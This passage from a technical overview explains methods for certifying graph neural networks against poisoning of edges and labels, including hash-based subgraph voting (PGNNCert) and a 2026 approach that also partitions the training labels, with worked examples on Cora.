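The bound on the difference between a real network with w units per layer and the idealised, infinitely wide version shrinks in proportion to ln w/√w, so going from 16 units to 1,024 reduces it only by a factor of about three. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) notes that the label guarantees may be incomplete for finite networks, and proposes a general method that certifies standard training directly. The label certificate also becomes much slower with more labelled nodes, and graphs the size of Cora-ML or CiteSeer are about the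 largest it can handle.

Voting avoids these restrictions by changing the model. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents PGNNCert, which uses a hash function to assign each edge to one of S subgraphs, trains a separate classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A changed edge affects only one subgraph, so its combined effects on the weights and the neighbourhood can change only one vote. If 50 classifiers split 30 to 15 between the two leading classes, seven changed edges can't alter the result. A planted account counts as one changed edge for each of its links.

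But splitting Cora's 5,429 edges into 50 subgraphs would leave each classifier with only about 109 edges, and most nodes would have no neighbours. The classifiers also share the same training labels, so one flipped label could affect every vote. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) divides the labels among the classifiers as well. On Cora, splitting 140 labels 20 ways would leave each classifier with seven, at best one per class, so each classifier adds its own predicted labels before the final training. The paper describes the result as the first effective certificate for node classification against both label and structure poisoning.
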